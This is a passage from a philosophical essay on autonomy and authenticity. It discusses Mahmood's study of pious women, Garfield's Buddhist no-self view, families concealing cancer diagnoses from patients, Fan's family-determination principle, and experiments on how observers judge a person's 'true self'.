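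Herr argues that autonomy is an ideal of modern liberal societies, while people everywhere share moral capacity, the ability to tell right from wrong and live accordingly. She therefore does not conclude that the women deserve less respect. Moral capacity is a good reason to treat the women as equals, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular preference speaks for the person who holds it, because Oppressed Olivia, the woman raised to be subservient, has moral capacity too.

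### Agency without resistance

Mahmood's main claim is that people exercise agency, the capacity to act and to bring about change in oneself or the world, in the ways they live up to norms as well as in resisting them. She thinks that feminist scholars had come to look for agency mostly in resistance, and so searched for signs of hidden protest when they studied women in conservative religious movements. Her example is a pianist who gains the ability to play by submitting for years to a strict and often painful discipline. She takes from Michel Foucault the idea that the power relations that subordinate a person also give her the abilities with which she acts.

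In *From Opposition to Creativity*, Muhammad Velji (2024) defends Mahmood against several critics. Rosa Vasilaki objects that Mahmood ignores how religion holds women back, and that feminist change has always come from opposition. Sindre Bangstad thinks Mahmood's approach ends in relativism and makes it hard to call any practice oppressive. The Pakistani scholar Afiya Zia asks what these women could be emancipated into if equality is not the goal. Sadia Abbas, whose criticism is the most searching, thinks "agency" has become a consolation that lets scholars find something to admire in women's suffering and stop asking for an end to it.

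Velji answers that people who define their goals purely by opposing an oppressive norm tend to carry parts of it with them, and that nobody can say in advance what a just society will look like. He also points out that for Mahmood, rebellion takes training, just as obedience does. A woman who has learned to feel exposed without a veil will not feel free just because someone has persuaded her that the veil means something different. Serene Khader (2016), in *Do Muslim Women Need Freedom?*, argues that feminism doesn't require any particular attitude to tradition as such, so a feminist can criticise an unjust custom without asking Amal to give up her religion.

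In *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject* (2006), Mahmood herself replies that she neither recommends the women's way of life nor wants critics to fall silent. She asks them to accept that they might learn something, and reminds them that the American campaign to save Afghan women from the burqa helped justify a war.

Mahmood argues convincingly that Amal is an agent, because it takes skill and persistence to change what one feels. But this doesn't show that her preference has authority; a person can put great skill into acquiring a desire that others have pressed on her. The comparison with the pianist hides this, since a piano teacher doesn't demand more submission from girls than from boys. Mahmood acknowledges that the ideal of shyness contains a male view of women's bodies, and that Muslims expect it of women especially. The philosopher Natalie Stoljar has argued that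 a preference shaped by oppressive ideas of femininity is not autonomous, however carefully the woman has reflected on it. If she is right, reasoning her way to shyness as an adult did not make Amal's preference autonomous.

That seems too strict, because it puts Amal in the same position as a girl whose parents punished her for speaking up. Amal's family wasn't devout, she took up the practice knowing what it was, and she could apparently have stopped without losing her home or her livelihood. Others have strong reason not to interfere, and her friends have a reason to help. They can still ask why God should want more shyness from her than from her brother. The punished girl may lower her eyes in the same way and feel just as uncomfortable when she doesn't, but her feeling is much weaker evidence of what she would have wanted.

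### No self to be true to

The mosque women believed that each of them had a self to improve and would answer to God for it, whereas Buddhist philosophers have traditionally denied that anyone has a self. The American philosopher Jay Garfield defends this doctrine in *Losing Ourselves* (2022), drawing on Candrakīrti, an Indian Buddhist of the seventh century, and on David Hume. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that human beings are persons but neither are nor have selves, and that believing otherwise makes them egoistic and hinders their moral development.

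The self that Candrakīrti rejects is something that owns a person's body and mind and stays the same while they change. He compared a person to a chariot. Neither the wheels nor the axle is the chariot, but no further object exists besides the parts. "Chariot" is a useful name for parts that work together, just as "Amal" is a name for a body, feelings, memories and habits that depend on one another. Cohen thought that a chooser stands behind a person's aims, which Candrakīrti would deny.

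According to a review of the book in Reading Religion, Garfield thinks people become persons through the many roles they play among others. So he doesn't deny that Amal exists or that she has a character. He told the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that the tendency to see oneself as a self is innate, and compared it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after one has measured them. If he is right, a strong sense of having found one's real self is no evidence that one has a real self.

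This would rule out Rousseau's recommended search for a core self. It would also make authenticity a doubtful ideal, since someone who keeps asking whether her life expresses her true self is strengthening the belief that Garfield wants her to lose. But a more modest kind of authenticity would survive. The nurse's friends can say that the management post doesn't suit her without assuming she has a hidden essence, and Arpaly and Schroeder's test doesn't need one either. The nurse would lose the thought that she owes something to the person she already is, and if her habits are only habits, she may have good reason to change them.

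Buddhists have long trained their feelings by a method like Amal's. In loving-kindness meditation, a person silently wishes happiness to a friend, then to a stranger, and then to somebody she dislikes, even if she feels no goodwill towards him at first.

Some people sympathetic to Buddhism criticize Garfield's version of the doctrine. Secular Buddhist Network's *Rethinking not-self* notes that he sets aside rebirth, karma and nirvana, which gave earlier Buddhists much of their reason for wanting to be rid of the self. Without these, he has to show that losing the self makes people better in this life, yet many generous people have firmly believed they had selves. Blaine Snow, also disappointed, describes the Buddhist teaching in *Losing What Self?* (2023) as the claim that people harm themselves by misunderstanding what their self is. That is easier to accept than the claim that there is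 no self, and it leaves more room for authenticity, since a person could be true to a character she knows can change.

On Garfield's view, Amna could not complain that the weeping worshippers were failing to express their real selves. Her complaint that they wept to earn merit would become more serious, because he thinks people should give up such concern for themselves.

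## The family that keeps a cancer diagnosis from the patient

Amal decided for herself to become shy, whatever had shaped her reasons. In Lulu Wang's film *The Farewell* (2019), a family makes a much bigger decision for a grandmother, whom everybody calls Nai Nai, without her knowledge. Doctors in Changchun, China, have found that she has advanced lung cancer and give her about three months. Her younger sister collects the results and tells her that the scan shows only "benign shadows". Relatives fly in from Japan and the United States to see her one last time, pretending they have come for a grandson's wedding. Billi, a granddaughter who grew up in New York, thinks Nai Nai should know, but the hospital doctor goes along with the family.

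Wang based the story on her own grandmother's illness. The case is hard because Nai Nai hid her husband's cancer from him until he was near death, so she would probably expect her family to do the same for her. If so, leaving the decision to them may express who she is. But she isn't governing herself in any obvious sense, since nobody has asked her what she wants.

### How many patients would rather not know

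For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured, then asked what the doctor should tell the patient and who should decide whether to use machines that would prolong life a little.

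| | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient that death is likely | Let the patient decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Most of the Korean Americans (57 per cent) wanted the family to decide about life support. In every ethnic group, at least nine in ten thought the doctor should tell the family the diagnosis. Ethnicity predicted the answers better than education or income did.

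Ethnicity predicted individual answers much less well. Nearly half of the Korean Americans thought the patient should know, so a doctor who guessed a Korean patient's view from her ethnicity would do little better than chance. Age also mattered: only a quarter of the Korean Americans over eighty favoured telling the patient, against about half of the younger ones. Concealment is not unique to Asian families either. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90 per cent of American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97 per cent had a policy of telling them.

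The interviewers asked what a doctor should do for a patient, not what each person would want for herself. Newer research suggests that the two answers often differ. In *To Tell or Not to Tell*, Lou and Liu (2022) surveyed 571 older people in Shanghai. About a third wanted to know their own diagnosis and thought their loved ones should know theirs. Another 16 per cent would leave the matter to others. The remaining half wanted to know their own diagnosis but would hide a loved one's.

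Li, Walker and Nie (2025), in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, report interviews with 36 patients, relatives and medical staff in Beijing and Tianjin. Most favoured family control when they thought as relatives, and most wanted to know and decide when they imagined being the patient. The interviewees explained this difference by *xinli chengshou nengli*, the mental capacity to bear bad news, which they believed they had but doubted in others.

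This weakens the inference from what Nai Nai did for her husband to what she would want for herself. Many people hide the truth from those they love but would be angry to learn that someone had hidden it from them, and she may have been one of them. She could also have expected the lie without wanting it.

*Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of Chinese studies in which about 90 per cent of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis and half of the relatives concealed it. In Japan, Hirasako found that 54 of 63 cancer patients wanted to know. Doctors had not told 20 of them, in seven cases because relatives objected.

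Japanese practice has since changed a great deal. According to The Japan Times' *Japan's take on the issue of diagnosis* (2005), 140 hospitals reported telling only 46 per cent of terminally ill patients the truth, but nearly all of the families. *Impact of Diagnosis Nondisclosure on Quality of Dying in Cancer Patients* (Hiratsuka, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from the families of 46,672 Japanese people who had died of cancer and found that only 9.4 per cent of the patients had not known the diagnosis. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first came from hospitals and the second from bereaved relatives, but the difference is too large for method alone to explain.

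### What doctors may do

A 1998 Chinese law told doctors to inform patients "or their family members", treating the two equally. The National People's Congress's *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since 2021, favours the patient. Medical staff must explain her illness to her and get her express consent before surgery or special treatment. They may turn to close relatives instead only if explaining this to her is impossible or "inappropriate". Some Chinese lawyers think "inappropriate" covers patients who need protection from the news, and most families who conceal a diagnosis say the patient needs that protection. Nai Nai's doctor could therefore probably defend what he did. In a survey of medical staff in Nanjing that Hu and colleagues cite, 70.5 per cent favoured telling patients directly, but in practice 72.1 per cent left it to the families.

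Japanese law leaves doctors considerable discretion over what they disclose. In 1995 the Supreme Court excused a doctor who told a woman she had gallstones when he suspected gallbladder cancer. Since 1997 the Medical Care Act has asked doctors to try to explain treatment properly and gain the patient's understanding. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a doctor who keeps a terminal diagnosis from a patient must at least consider telling the family. Government guidelines on end-of-life care, revised in 2018, make the patient's decision the basis of treatment.

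Taiwan has gone furthest in protecting patients' choices by law. Its Patient Right to Autonomy Act, in force since 2019, gives the patient a right to know her diagnosis. Doctors may also inform her relatives unless she objects, but relatives may not obstruct what she chooses. *On Taiwan Patient Right to Autonomy Act* lists respect for patients' autonomy in medical decisions as one of the law's three main objectives.

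### Fan's rival principle

Ruiping Fan, a philosopher in Hong Kong, would say that Billi is judging her relatives by a principle that isn't theirs. In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997), he distinguished a Western principle of autonomy from an East Asian one. The Western principle lets the individual decide, treats her good as a matter of what she values, and prizes independence. Under the East Asian principle, the family decides as a single autonomous unit. Her good is objective, so others may know it as well as she does, and dependence within a harmonious family is prized. If Fan is right, Nai Nai's relatives haven't tried and failed to respect her individual choice, because their principle doesn't require them to respect it.

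In *East Asian Family and Biomedical Ethics*, Hattori quotes a passage from Fan that shows how far this principle goes. Suppose a patient refuses treatment because he thinks his life is no longer worth living, but his family disagrees on the basis of the objective good. The doctor would not follow the patient's wish, even if the patient is competent. The patient is not handing his decision over to his family, since he is trying to make it himself.

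Fan (2015), in *Informed Consent*, gives another defense of family decisions, based more on authenticity. He argues that we respect a person's decisions because they come from her own values, and that not every decision by a competent adult does. Illness can leave a patient confused, and her family, knowing the story of her life, may see better than she can which treatment fits it. He draws here on Charles Taylor's account of identity.

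This is a good reason to include the family in the discussion, but not to exclude the patient, and it depends on relatives understanding her correctly. One relative told Li and colleagues that it was hard to know whether a patient would want the truth, because families don't discuss concealment with the patient. The relative preferred silence as the safer option, although most people interviewed would not have chosen it for themselves.

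Fan's better example is elderly Koreans who refuse life-prolonging treatment, probably to save money for their children. A doctor who just records such a refusal may be recording a father's habit of putting his children first. The children know the habit and can refuse to benefit from it. But Kenji Hattori points out that family love can also add to the pressure to refuse treatment. Families in Japan have become smaller, and the harder a few relatives work to care for a sick man, the more he may feel he is a nuisance. The American philosopher John Hardwig has argued that a person who burdens his family too heavily may have a duty to die. Hattori thinks East Asians, with their ideal of family love, have more reason than American individualists to worry about this argument.

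Fan's principle may not support what Nai Nai's family did. It requires each person to decide harmoniously with the others, and she took no part in the decision. In a similar case that a relative described to Hu and colleagues, the family also reached agreement without the patient. The eldest uncle had the final say and was absolutely opposed to telling the grandmother. His youngest brother, who was paying for most of the treatment, agreed with him, and everyone else followed.

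Ho Chuen Kwan objects that Fan has misread Confucianism. Kwan argues that classical Confucian harmony is peaceful cooperation between people of different moral character, who don't have to agree, and that each person should do what he believes is right rather than what his family wants. Tse, Chong and Fok also argue, in *Breaking bad news* (2004), that Chinese ideas about autonomy and avoiding harm do not justify concealment. So people who share Fan's tradition contest his account of what East Asian families owe a patient.

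### A person through other people

Billi's uncle tells her that Westerners think a person's life belongs to that person, whereas in the East it is part of a whole. Many African philosophers have defended a related idea, expressed in the southern African proverb "a person is a person through other persons".

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that human beings aren't born persons. They become persons by taking their place in a community and meeting its obligations, and they can fail. On this view the community comes before the individual, and an elder is more fully a person than a child. Nai Nai, who raised the family and still gives the orders at the wedding, therefore has more standing than any of the relatives who are deciding what she may know, so Menkiti's account doesn't clearly support the uncle.

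The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti went too far. In his more moderate view, a person's relations with others partly make her who she is, but she also has reason and a capacity for choice, which let her question what her community expects. He cites an Akan proverb that compares the clan to a cluster of trees, which look like one mass from a distance but stand separately up close. This gives the family a large role, but also a reason to ask the patient what she wants.

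Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, turned such ideas into a principle of right action in 2007. He holds that an act is right so far as it promotes harmony, which has two parts: people share a way of life, thinking of themselves as "we", and they care about one another's good. Nai Nai's relatives care enough about her good to cross the world. But they share a way of life with her less fully, because everyone at the wedding except her knows that they are saying goodbye. So Metz's principle gives a reason against the lie that doesn't depend on valuing individual choice.

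Even the view that a self literally includes other people leaves room for this reason. Mortimer quotes Yasuo Deguchi, the Japanese philosopher whose theory might have helped Hana. Deguchi compares the individual to the head of an organisation, who makes the final decision after the departments have deliberated. On this comparison the final decision belongs to Nai Nai, but her family has deliberated and acted without informing her.

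### Dependence and being controlled

In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama distinguished two self-construals, or ways people understand themselves. Someone with an independent construal sees herself as a separate individual whose own thoughts and feelings explain what she does. Someone with an interdependent construal understands herself through her relationships and adjusts to what others expect. Markus and Kitayama thought the first was typical of Americans and the second of Japanese and many other peoples. If Nai Nai thinks of herself mainly as a mother and a sister, a decision she made alone would not obviously express her better than one her family made.

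Later research has challenged the contrast. In 2002, Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier pooled the available surveys and found that European Americans were no more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos, and no less collectivistic than Japanese or Koreans. Yet Korean Americans and European Americans gave Blackhall's interviewers very different answers, perhaps because of something narrower than a kind of self, such as a belief about what bad news does to the sick. In 2016, Vivian Vignoles and colleagues published a study that measured seven ways of being independent or interdependent in 55 cultural groups across 33 countries. A group could be independent in some ways and interdependent in others, so the groups did not fall on a single scale from West to East.

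Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and colleagues (2003) questioned the assumption that autonomy goes with independence. They asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they would follow certain cultural practices, some individualist and some collectivist. People might follow a practice because others would make them, because they would feel guilty otherwise, or because they valued it. In all four countries, those who acted for reasons they endorsed reported greater well-being, for both kinds of practice. Chirkov and colleagues concluded that autonomy means acting willingly, whereas independence means not relying on others. A person can therefore have either without the other. A Korean daughter who consults her parents about everything, for example, may do so willingly.

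The study is limited because contented people may simply be more inclined to say that they value what they do, and Oppressed Olivia would have told the researchers that she willingly serves her husband. It still shows that people can depend on others without feeling controlled by them. Nai Nai willingly depends on her family in most things, but she can't willingly leave this decision to them because she doesn't know about it.

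### Relational autonomy

Philosophers had made a similar point in *Relational Autonomy*, a collection of feminist essays edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar in 2000. The editors used the title as an umbrella term for theories of the kind that Herr applied to the mosque women. On the weaker theories, a person's relations with others develop and sustain the abilities she needs to govern herself. For example, a frightened patient may understand her options only when her daughter is there to ask the questions. On the stronger theories, including Marina Oshana's, having the right relations with others is part of what it means to be autonomous.

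John Christman accepts the weaker claim but criticised the stronger one in 2004. If autonomy requires relationships free of domination, then someone who has thought carefully and wants to live under another's authority doesn't count as autonomous, and others have less reason to listen to her. Suppose Nai Nai had told her doctor, after careful thought, that her elder son should make all her medical decisions, as sons did when she was young. A doctor who held a strong theory might override her instruction because the family is unequal, which would be a strange way to respect her. Christman's objection is convincing here, and the weaker theories give the doctor enough reason to involve the family.

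### Leaving the decision to someone else

A patient who says "talk to my son" has made a decision, as a client does when she lets a lawyer act for her. One woman in the Beijing and Tianjin interviews wanted to be told only a little, very slowly, and by her family, because a doctor announcing a terminal illness seemed to her like a judge passing a death sentence. Defenders of autonomy can fully support her choice. Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask each patient whether she wants to hear about her illness and make the decisions herself or leave both to her family. They add that forcing self-determination on a patient who doesn't want it may be paternalistic.

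Ryan Nash, a contributor to Fan's book, objects to this proposal on the grounds that asking the individual what she prefers already applies an individualist system to her. He is right that the question isn't neutral, because it treats the patient as the person who can settle who decides. Also, if the doctor asks only after the scan, she can infer from the question that the news is bad. Doctors can avoid this by asking every patient at the first appointment. Nash's objection would remain, but the question does little harm to a patient who is happy to answer "my son", and not asking can do great harm to a patient who would answer differently.

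Li and colleagues interviewed a woman with acute leukaemia whose husband had told her that she had "some problems" and would recover with infusions. Her doctor recommended a bone marrow transplant in each course of treatment, and she refused every time because she thought she didn't need one. After more than a year and five courses, she learned her diagnosis and accepted the transplant. She, rather than her family, had made the decision to refuse, but she made it badly because her husband had lied to her.

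Nai Nai never handed over her decision. To do so, she would have had to know at least roughly what she was giving up and be able to take the decision back. Her family has only its knowledge of what she is like, including what she did for her husband. That knowledge can give them a reason to keep quiet while she asks nothing, just as the girl's love of her melody gave her doctors a reason to let her play, but it gives them far less reason once she asks. Hu and colleagues report that one patient went into the consulting room alone and asked the doctor what was wrong with her. He called in her child, who conferred with him and the family about how much to disclose. By asking, the patient had expressed a preference of her own, and it should have outweighed any theory of who she was.

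All of this is compatible with autonomy as a ground of authority, though not with the picture of a patient who reads the leaflets and decides alone. Fan's claim that a family may overrule a competent patient does challenge autonomy, because if he is right, her answer doesn't matter. Surveys can't refute his claim, since he thinks her good doesn't depend on what she wants. But he then needs some evidence that concealment does patients good.

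The evidence so far suggests that hiding the diagnosis does not help patients. Hiratsuka and colleagues matched informed and uninformed patients on characteristics that affect whether families tell them. Relatives said the informed patients had better deaths on 14 of 18 measures and better care on every measure. But families who can talk about death may differ in other ways that the matching missed, and no one could ask the patients. Li and colleagues also cite Chinese research in which concealment did not reduce anxiety or depression. Wang's grandmother was still alive six years after her diagnosis, which her family could reasonably see as support for the lie. But doctors often misjudge how long a patient has left, and nobody knows how she would have fared if told.

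## The preacher torn between faith and desire: whom observers call the real person

Nai Nai's relatives used a lifetime's knowledge of her to guess what she would want. People also judge who strangers really are, on much less evidence, and psychologists have run experiments to find out how. One of the best known uses a story based on the life of Mark Pierpont.

Pierpont was an evangelical Christian who tried to "cure" gay people of their desires. He started by handing out tracts in gay bars and later travelled the world, sometimes speaking to crowds of thousands. He was also attracted to men, and constantly fought it. The American philosopher Joshua Knobe (2011) retold his story in the *New York Times*, drawing on the documentary *Protagonist*, in which Pierpont recalls being glad that his own desires disgusted him.

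Knobe points out that "be true to yourself" is useless advice here because people can understand it in two opposite ways. One observer may say that Pierpont has always wanted to be with another man and merely picked up from society the idea that this is wrong, so he would express who he is by escaping his religious beliefs. Another may say that he is fundamentally a Christian whose desires get in the way of the life he values, so he would betray himself by sleeping with a man. The two observers agree about what Pierpont feels and believes but disagree about which part is the real Pierpont.

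Many philosophers hold a view close to the second reading. Pierpont rejects his attraction much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict rejects his craving. In the Uehiro Centre's *What is my "true self"?* (2011), the philosopher Alexandre Erler notes that most philosophers define people by their commitments, whereas the general public tends to prefer the first reading.

### Mark the evangelical and Mark the humanist

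A true-self attribution is an observer's judgement that some trait, desire or change belongs to another person's true self. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) suspected that such judgements depend on what the observer thinks is good, and tested this in three studies.

In the first study, 130 people read twelve short descriptions, each of a man who had changed. Four men had changed for the better (for instance, from a deadbeat father to a good one), four for the worse, and four in a neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants said whether each change came from the man's true self, "the deepest, most essential aspect of his being", from his surface self, meaning things he had learned from society or other people, or from "none of the above". They then rated how far the man was now being true to himself. Participants attributed good changes to the true self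 more often than bad ones, and they rated the men as truer to themselves after good changes than after bad ones.

In the second study, 201 people described themselves as liberal or conservative and read about eight changes in a person's beliefs or behaviour. Four were in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy, and four were in a liberal direction, such as from sexism to a belief in equality. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling him to change. Each group agreed more when the person had moved towards its own views.

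The third study used Pierpont's story. As Knobe explains in his talk *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*, each participant read one of two versions. In one, an evangelical called Mark teaches that homosexuality is a sin and coaches people in resisting it, but is attracted to men. In the other, Mark is a secular humanist who teaches that there is nothing wrong with being gay and coaches people in overcoming prejudice, but feels disgust towards gay people. In both versions, Mark admits to his feelings and describes them as a personal struggle. The experimenters asked whether Mark's belief was part of his true self.

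According to *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), liberals tended to say that the humanist's belief belonged to his true self and the evangelical's did not, and conservatives tended to say the reverse. Each side thought that each man had picked up the part it disliked from the surrounding culture. If people identified the true self with considered beliefs, they would say that both men's beliefs belonged to it, and if they identified it with feelings, they would say that neither did.

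The first study's wording is flawed because it defined the surface self as whatever someone learned from others, so a trait could not be both learned and deep. A participant who thought that a man had learned patience from his wife, and that patience was now central to him, could only choose "none of the above". By this definition Amal's shyness would be superficial, however thoroughly she had made it her own. The study therefore shows how people sort changes using the experimenters' distinction between surface and deep.

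### Repeating the experiments with 803 people

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans, who answered both sets of questions in a single online survey. The work was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, which records the review, gives it the highest grade for protection against bias. One reviewer thought the researchers should exclude careless respondents whatever the results were, and doing so did not change the findings.

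Both of the original findings held up. Participants attributed about 68 per cent of the good changes to the true self, just over half of the bad ones and just over a third of the neutral ones. When they rated how far someone was being true to himself, on a scale from 1 to 9, the average was 6.8 after a good change and 5.2 after a bad one. The second study gave these average ratings, on the same scale, of how far the person's true self had emerged:

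| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

An effect size measures how strong an effect is, whereas a significance test measures only how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Lee and Feldman used partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that an effect explains, after setting aside the variation that other parts of the design explain. It ranges from 0 to 1, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above .14 is large. The effect size for the difference between good, bad and neutral changes was .20, compared with .39 in the original. For the match between the observer's politics and the direction of the change, it was .35, compared with .04 in the original.

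The first figure fell, as often happens when researchers repeat a small study with a larger sample. The second rose to almost nine times its original size, which is unusual. The original study made everyone choose a side, but Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent, which may have separated liberals from conservatives more cleanly. The independents rated the two kinds of change almost equally.

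The effect size was large, but the average gap between a person's two ratings was modest, at about 1.2 points for liberals and 1.1 for conservatives. Conservatives rated even the liberal changes above the middle of the scale, perhaps because some of those changes, such as a greedy person becoming generous, appeal to nearly everyone.

Goodness strongly influences judgements about the true self, but so do people's ideas about what bosses and boyfriends are like. When a boss changed for the worse, 59 per cent of participants attributed the change to his true self, but only 44 per cent did so when a boss changed for the better. They may have suspected that a newly kind boss wanted something from his staff. Participants were also slightly more likely to attribute a boyfriend's change to his true self when he turned bad than when he improved.

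Lee and Feldman left the study based on Pierpont out of their replication because they considered religion a sensitive topic on which American opinion was changing fast. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Value Judgments and the True Self*, lists their replication as the only one of the 2014 paper. The catalogue therefore lists no direct replication of the experiment with the two Marks.

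The philosopher Simon Cullen's *When do circumstances excuse?* (2018) reports the experiment closest to this case. In it, 403 adults read about Mark, a Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong, is attracted to men and has vowed to stay celibate. After a bad fight with his father, Mark shares a bottle of wine with his friend Bill, and they have sex. Participants rated eight explanations, four about Mark himself, such as his being gay, and four about his situation, such as the influence of his new friends. The more participants disapproved of homosexuality, the more they favoured explanations about the situation (a correlation of .45, where 1 would be a perfect match) and the less they favoured explanations about Mark (−.32). Those who disapproved were also less likely to agree that Mark had shown "who he most truly is, deep down".

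### Misanthropes, Tibetans and the families of dementia patients

This optimism about the true self does not seem to be peculiar to cheerful people or to Americans. *The True Self*, a review by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reports that Julian De Freitas and colleagues found it even among people with a low opinion of humanity. They also found it in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people are supposed to think of themselves mainly through their relationships. Hindu Indians and Buddhist Tibetans considered moral traits more central to a person than any other psychological trait, even though the Tibetans explicitly deny that there is a self.

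The belief is also hard to remove. Researchers have managed it only by telling participants outright that someone's true self was bad, and even then participants saw it as less strongly bad than they see a true self as good when told nothing. Lee and Feldman also asked people directly. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants on average rated their own true selves 83 for goodness and 15 for badness, and the average person's true self 72 and 27.

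In 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked what makes someone the same person over time. Philosophers had traditionally given this role to a person's memories of her own life, as Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) explain. Strohminger and Nichols had people imagine that one aspect of someone's mind had changed, such as her memories, preferences or morals, and judge how far she was still the same person. Changes to moral traits made the greatest difference. Wong and Feldman replicated the finding in 2025. Later studies found the same pattern whether the change came from ageing, a medical treatment or a supernatural event.

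Strohminger and Nichols then studied the families of real patients. Frontotemporal dementia mainly damages a patient's moral capacities, so a considerate man may become callous. In 2015 they reported that relatives of these patients saw a deeper change in them than relatives saw in people with Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects memory, or with a disease that affects movement. Across all these illnesses, how far relatives still saw the same person depended almost entirely on whether the patient's moral capacities had survived.

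These relatives, unlike participants in a survey, knew the people they were judging. But Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, a discussion among scholars, calls for better definitions of the terms in this research, and the dementia study shows why. A woman whose husband has stopped being kind may well say that he isn't the man she married because she has lost what she loved in him, even if kindness was never his deepest trait. Pierpont, by contrast, is plainly the same person throughout, and the observers disagree about which of his motives represents who he really is.

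*Addiction, Identity, Morality* (2019), by Brian Earp and colleagues, examined why people tend to say that someone who becomes addicted to drugs is no longer the same person. The first four studies fitted the idea that people see addicts as having strayed from a good true self. But in those studies a medical drug had improved the taker's character and a recreational drug had made it worse, so participants might have been reacting to the type of drug rather than to the change in character. Earp and colleagues ran further studies to separate the two, and concluded that the perceived decline in moral character mattered most.

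### Sandra's three conflicts

If people judge an addict this way, they may be judging Frankfurt's famous example the same way. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, a post on an experimental philosophy blog, Knobe (2024) argues that they are. He describes three versions of a woman called Sandra.

In the first version, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people think the craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers usually explain this by saying that she rejects it. In the second, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin, but she wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in with her friends, who use the drug. She rejects the aversion, but people don't conclude that it is foreign to her. Knobe infers that in the first version people were reacting to the badness of heroin, not to Sandra's rejection of her craving.

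The third version removes the moral difference. Sandra, a student, strongly wants to study subject A and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that this is a mistake and that she should concentrate on B. Knobe says that most people see the desire for A as the one that comes from her true self, so endorsement seems to count against a desire in this case.

The post reports no experiments or numbers about Sandra, but published experiments support parts of its argument. The second Sandra resembles a character in a 2009 study by Knobe and Erica Roedder, which Newman and colleagues describe. The character, loosely modelled on Huckleberry Finn, believes that he should favour his own race but sometimes feels pulled to treat people equally, and wishes that he didn't. Participants said that he valued equality although he rejected the impulse. When the character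 instead believed in equality and felt pulled towards discrimination, participants said that he did not value discrimination. This fits the suspicion that readers see Huck's kindness as his real self partly because they approve of it.

Evidence for the third Sandra is weaker. After Knobe's talk, the psychologist Joshua Greene asked him whether he had tried a morally neutral conflict, such as one between becoming a philosopher and becoming a dancer. Knobe replied that people generally tend to favour feeling over reflection, which he called the "anti-Aristotle effect". But the example he gave was the experiment with the two Marks, which involves a moral conflict. Strohminger and colleagues cite other studies in which people considered feelings closer to the self than cooler states of mind, though these are only indirect evidence about Sandra's choice of subject.

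Even if most people react as Knobe says, his examples vary more than one thing. The second Sandra wants to like heroin only to fit in, which makes her wish look shallow as well as bad. The third Sandra reads about A at night and writes about it in her journal, while nothing suggests that she enjoys B. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view that deep, well-connected motives represent a person best, that difference would make A more her own. To isolate endorsement, an experimenter would have to give Sandra two equally deep attachments and have her approve of only one.

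Frankfurt could also reply, correctly, that his theory is about what makes a desire a person's own, so a survey of other people's opinions can't refute it. But the theory owes much of its appeal to the reader's sense that the addict's craving isn't really the addict's own, and if that sense comes from a dislike of addiction, it isn't evidence for the theory. Frankfurt's defenders should use examples in which the reader doesn't care which desire wins.

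### Whether the real Pierpont is only the observer's favourite

Maffly-Kipp, Rivera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of True Self-Attributions on the Endorsement of Retributive and Restorative Justice*, gave 521 students a description of a crime. The more the students attributed the crime to the offender's true self, the more they favoured retribution and the less they favoured a restorative response. A second study with 404 people gave the same result. If these attributions mostly reflect the observer's values, offenders may be treated more harshly or more leniently for reasons that have little to do with who they are.

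The findings also cast doubt on the idea that authenticity can give a preference authority. Suppose that one friend tells Pierpont that his attraction to men is the real him, and another says that his faith is. They have the same information, and the experiments suggest that they disagree because one thinks homosexuality is fine and the other thinks it is a sin. If there is a fact about which is the real Pierpont, it can't depend on his friends' moral views, so their judgements are poor evidence of it. Each friend is also reasoning in a circle. He thinks that the attraction or the faith deserves support because it is truly Pierpont's, but he thinks it is truly Pierpont's because he already supports it. This is called a debunking argument because it explains why people hold a belief without giving any reason to think the belief is true.

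Some of the psychologists go further and doubt that there is a true self at all. Strohminger and colleagues, quoted by the British Psychological Society, write that the idea of especially authentic parts of the self that can stay hidden indefinitely "borders on the superstitious". In 1958 the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that anyone who claims to know other people's "real" selves can ignore what they actually want and bully them in the name of those selves.

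A biased judgement doesn't show that there is nothing to judge. Loyalty can lead supporters of two football teams to disagree about whether the same tackle was a foul, but there are still fouls. In football, though, a neutral person can check the supporters' opinions against the rules and video replays. Someone who believes in true selves needs a similar way to check judgements about them.

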